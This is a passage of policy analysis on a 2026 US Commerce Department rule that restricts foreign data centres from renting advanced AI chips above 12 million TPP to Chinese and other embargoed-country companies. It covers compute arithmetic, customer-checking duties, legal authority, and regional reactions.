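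The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issued its rule without waiting for the Senate. Its announcement, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), unusually describes the rule as "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council. WilmerHale sees this as a sign that the administration was divided over whether to issue the rule.

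The rule covers companies that are headquartered, or whose ultimate parent is headquartered, in Macau or one of 22 countries under a US arms embargo, including China, Russia and Iran. An exporter needs a licence to send advanced chips or servers to a foreign data centre if it knows that the centre gives or will give these companies access to more than 12 million TPP of computing power.

A provider can't stay under the 12 million by splitting one large cluster between two buildings, because BIS counts "linked data centres" together if they share resources and work as one, even if only a digital network connects them. WilmerHale's description of the count also suggests that BIS adds up the access of all the covered companies, so ten Chinese start-ups with 80 H100s each could together trigger the requirement.

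The rule also applies to chips that a data centre already has, so the data centre needs a licence for the change of use if it starts renting them to covered companies above the threshold. Data centres that were already doing this before the rule came out have 90 days from 19 November, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence if they want to continue. BIS will consider applications case by case, according to the National Law Review (2026). That is more lenient than the presumption of denial Alibaba would face if it tried to put its own H200s in Kuala Lumpur.

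No licence is needed if the computing power is only for a commercial recommender system, such as software that chooses products for online shoppers or videos for social media users. The system must do nothing else, and the exporter must report the arrangement to BIS. This presumably lets Chinese retailers and video apps carry on their ordinary business, but the chips that rank videos can also train a language model, so BIS would need some way to check what the customer runs on them.

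A separate part of the rule requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, whatever their use, with an exemption for American companies. According to Holland & Knight, a similar requirement applies to the United Arab Emirates, with an exception for preapproved companies. BIS also made it harder for Chinese chip designers to have their advanced chips manufactured abroad.

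### What 12 million TPP can do

An H100 has a TPP of 15,832, so 758 of them are just enough to exceed the threshold. The National Law Review calculates that 334 of Nvidia's newer B200s would also exceed it. The Diffusion Rule would have let a single customer buy more than twice the threshold amount in a year without a licence.

Since TPP multiplies speed by bit length, dividing 12 million by 16 gives the threshold in trillions of 16-bit operations per second, which is 750,000 trillion, or 7.5 × 10^17. At 40% of peak speed for 90 days, a cluster at the threshold could perform

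7.5 × 10^17 × 0.4 × 90 × 86,400 ≈ 2.3 × 10^24 FLOP.

The table shows how long the same cluster would need for some of the training runs and legal thresholds in the earlier disputes.

| Training run or threshold | FLOP | Time on 758 H100s |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 3.1 × 10^23 | 12 days |
| EU threshold for systemic risk | 10^25 | 13 months |
| Meta's largest Llama 3 model | 3.8 × 10^25 | 4 years |
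| Threshold in SB 1047 and SB 53 | 10^26 | Over 10 years |

A company that wants to train a frontier model in a few months therefore has to rent far more than the threshold allows. A cluster like the one DeepSeek said it used for V3 would, if it were in Malaysia, be 2.7 times the threshold.

But the rule also covers many smaller projects, because BIS counts how much computing power a customer can use at once, not how much it uses in total or for what. A Chinese company that rented 800 H100s for a week would exceed the threshold, though it could perform only about 1.9 × 10^23 FLOP. If it rented 700 for two years, it would stay below the threshold and could perform about 90 times as many operations, enough to exceed the EU's threshold for systemic risk. The rule would also cover a Chinese company that rented 800 H100s to run a chatbot rather than train one.

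Fine-tuning a published model or running a model for a small group of hackers usually takes much less than 12 million TPP, so the rule does little to restrict those uses. It could also allow a Chinese company to rent 700 H100s from each of several unconnected providers, as long as the company does separate work on each cluster. The company could not easily train one large model that way, because the clusters would have to exchange data constantly and BIS would probably consider them linked.

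### Checking a customer's customers

BIS now expects a chip seller to obtain information about the know-your-customer checks at the data centre it supplies, including whether anyone in China or another covered country directly or indirectly owns or controls a customer renting from the centre. Asking about ownership makes it harder for a Chinese company to rent through a subsidiary or a spin-off in Singapore.

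Holland & Knight report that, under BIS's explanation of the rule, a licence can be necessary even when the customer has no Chinese owner, if it trains models for a Chinese company or provides models to one. If a start-up in Jakarta rented 1,000 H100s to build a model for a company in Shanghai, the seller in America would need to know about the data centre, the start-up and the client.

Read literally, "providing" a model to a Chinese company could also include publishing its weights, since anyone in China can download them. BIS probably did not mean to require a licence whenever an Indonesian laboratory rents a large cluster to train an open model. But it would help if the final rule explicitly excluded published models.

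If the data centre cannot or will not answer the seller's questions, the rule presumes that the seller knows about a prohibited use. The seller must resolve the doubt before shipping. This stops a seller from protecting itself by not asking, as it could under the older end-use controls. It may also punish data centres that honestly don't know. An analyst in The Straits Times' *Not all data centres need to declare GPUs under new US rule* (2026) points out that some operators provide only the building and the electricity, and may not see who ultimately uses the computers. Many have also promised their clients confidentiality.

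### Whether such rentals were already illegal

BIS claims that some of what it now restricts was already illegal. It reads the 2023 phrase "for an entity" as having always covered chips exported on behalf of a Chinese company, including one that was the "exclusive or primary" remote user of a data centre, with the use of more than half the centre's computing power. BIS advises companies that violated this rule to report themselves.

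The two tests produce different results because the older one depends on the Chinese company's share of the data centre and the new one on the amount of computing power.

| H100s in the data centre | H100s rented by one Chinese company | Older test, as BIS now reads it | New test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 400 | 400 | Licence | No licence |
| 5,000 | 700 | No licence | No licence |
| 5,000 | 1,000 | No licence | Licence |
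| 5,000 | 3,000 | Licence | Licence |

BIS's position has some basis, although the National Law Review ridicules the idea that the ban had existed since 2023 without anyone noticing. Shipping a chip to Malaysia is an export, even though providing computing power may not be. If the data centre bought the chip to serve a single Chinese client, it is natural to say that the export was "for" that client. Before the new rule came out, Nvidia also required its cloud partners to limit Chinese business to 49%, which may mean it had already considered that a majority might cause legal trouble.

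Still, it seems unfair to penalise companies for failing to anticipate this reading. BIS had given general advice that supported the opposite reading, and had pressed Congress to pass Lawler's bill, apparently because it thought it lacked the necessary power. A company that could cite the old advice would have a good defence in court.

### Whether BIS has the authority

The legal argument for the new rule depends on which chips are involved. For chips that have not yet left the seller, BIS can argue that it is regulating an ordinary export based on how the buyer will use it, as it already does with equipment for Chinese chip factories. This seems a reasonable use of the 2018 Act, even though the rule's purpose is to stop a service.

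The argument is weaker for chips that are already installed. BIS treats a change from a permitted use to a prohibited one as a transfer within the country, which the Act lets it control. But the chip may not have moved or changed owner, and the only change may be that a Chinese customer has opened an account. WilmerHale also notes that BIS does not say which specific prohibition a 90-day licence would exempt a data centre from.

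The failure of Lawler's bill does not settle whether the law covers remote access, because Congress may leave a bill unpassed for many reasons. But a company that challenged the rule could quote BIS's old advice and the members of both parties who said the law did not cover it. The company might also object that BIS put the rule into force before the public could comment. *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026) reports that BIS relied on the 2018 Act to do that too. Comments are open until 19 January 2027.

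A foreign data centre operator might comply even if it expected to win in court, because it will want more American chips and BIS has threatened future export restrictions against operators that continue without a licence. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) reports that Commerce may also respond to countries that tolerate evasion, for instance with import restrictions.

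### American data centres and American companies

The new rule does not cover data centres inside the United States. A Chinese company that needs a licence to rent 1,000 H100s from Microsoft in Malaysia can rent the same number in Virginia without one and send the trained model back to China. This is hard to reconcile with BIS's stated aim of making it harder for Chinese companies to train advanced models on American chips.

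The omission follows from the law BIS used, which covers exports, because a chip in Virginia has never been exported. Lawler's bill would probably have filled the gap, because it defines remote access by where the user is in relation to the chip and does not require the chip to be abroad. There is also a practical case for treating American data centres differently, since US officials can subpoena their records and inspect them more easily. But the proposal that would have let officials know which foreign customers to ask about never became a rule.

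Suppliers can also ship chips to American companies without a licence in the five countries where chip imports otherwise need a US licence. They only have to tell BIS each month who the parties are, where the chips are going, and how many of each type they sent. Because the exemption only concerns where chips go, it does not allow an American company to rent them to Chinese customers above the threshold. BIS can more easily punish an American company than a foreign one for letting its chips disappear. But the exemption, like the Diffusion Rule's list of partner countries, does not depend on how well a company guards its chips.

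### Malaysia, Singapore and China

Malaysia's government accepted the rule quickly. Its trade minister, Johari Abdul Ghani, said anyone who wanted American chips had to follow American rules, according to Malaysiakini's *Malaysia seeks US clarification on AI chip restrictions, probes alleged re-exports*. He planned to tell all 117 approved data-centre projects about the rule, while asking Washington what it meant for services to third parties. A week after the announcement, his ministry still had no details of operators' Chinese customers. The government plans to make data centres disclose how many controlled chips they import, but does not expect to introduce its data-centre bill until 2027.

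The economic cost to Malaysia may be manageable. The Straits Times' *Malaysia talks with US on AI chip curbs, tightens controls* reports that CIMB, a Malaysian bank, estimated that economic growth in 2027 would be 0.19 percentage points lower in a worst case with six months of disruption and a quarter of construction postponed. Some politicians worried more about independence. Malaysiakini's *Malaysia to review AI chip shipments for illegal re-exports, says deputy minister* quotes an opposition member who asked whether a trade agreement with Washington might oblige Malaysia to join sanctions on China, its largest trading partner.

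Singapore does not enforce other countries' export controls, but Prime Minister Lawrence Wong offered to help American officials carry out checks there. He added that most of the advanced chips recorded as sold to Singapore never enter the country. Head Topics' *US Tightens AI Chip Exports to Singapore and Malaysia* reports that in 2025 Singapore accounted for 22% of Nvidia's revenue but used only 1% of its chips. Wong was more concerned about the chips that local companies and data centres use.

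China's commerce ministry accused Washington of interfering in normal business between Chinese companies and other countries, and threatened unspecified countermeasures (Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors*). It also said the rule departed from what Trump and Xi had agreed. The foreign ministry called the rule "economic coercion and long-arm jurisdiction". The charge of long-arm jurisdiction is at least partly fair, since an American agency is deciding whether a Malaysian company may serve a Chinese one in Malaysia. Washington answers that the Malaysian company chose to buy American technology, but there are few equally good alternatives.

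### From catching abusers to denying a rival

The identity checks proposed in 2024 were meant to help investigators find hackers, and Commerce could have cut off a customer only on evidence of malicious cyber activity. The November rule requires a licence based on a customer's nationality and owners, even if the customer has done nothing wrong. A Chinese hospital group that wanted 800 H100s to analyse medical scans would need one. A criminal group in a country without an arms embargo would not count towards the threshold, however many chips it rented.

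The rule makes sense if the danger is China's computing power as a whole. BIS has argued since 2022 that a civilian company may pass on what it learns to the army, so a hospital's promise of good behaviour would not be enough. The rule makes much less sense as protection against misuse in general. It also does not depend on whether anyone has tested the model for unintended aims. BIS could make such tests a condition of a licence, but that would be a new use of a system designed to restrict access.

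Denying access also gives up a means of oversight, because a provider can cut off a renter at any time, as Egan and Heim pointed out. If Washington let Chinese companies rent under supervision, officials could learn who was training large models and stop a run that looked dangerous. If it refuses, those companies have more reason to use shell companies, smuggled chips or Huawei chips, which Washington can't switch off. But supervision would not let officials recover a finished model once the customer had copied its weights to China. Case-by-case licensing could in principle combine denial with supervised access, but BIS has not yet shown how it will use this licensing.

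### Remote access in the AI Overwatch Act

Congress may soon give part of the rental ban a firmer legal basis. According to Lau and colleagues, the revised AI Overwatch Act would permanently ban selling the most advanced chips to China or giving China remote access to them. If that provision stays in the defence bill, companies will find it much harder to argue that American law does not cover renting out those chips.

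The Act might not settle the matter for older chips such as the H100 and H200, which many data centres in Southeast Asia already own. BIS might still have to rely on its November rule for those chips and defend its reading of the 2018 Act. In early December it was also unclear whether the ban on remote access would cover data centres in the United States.
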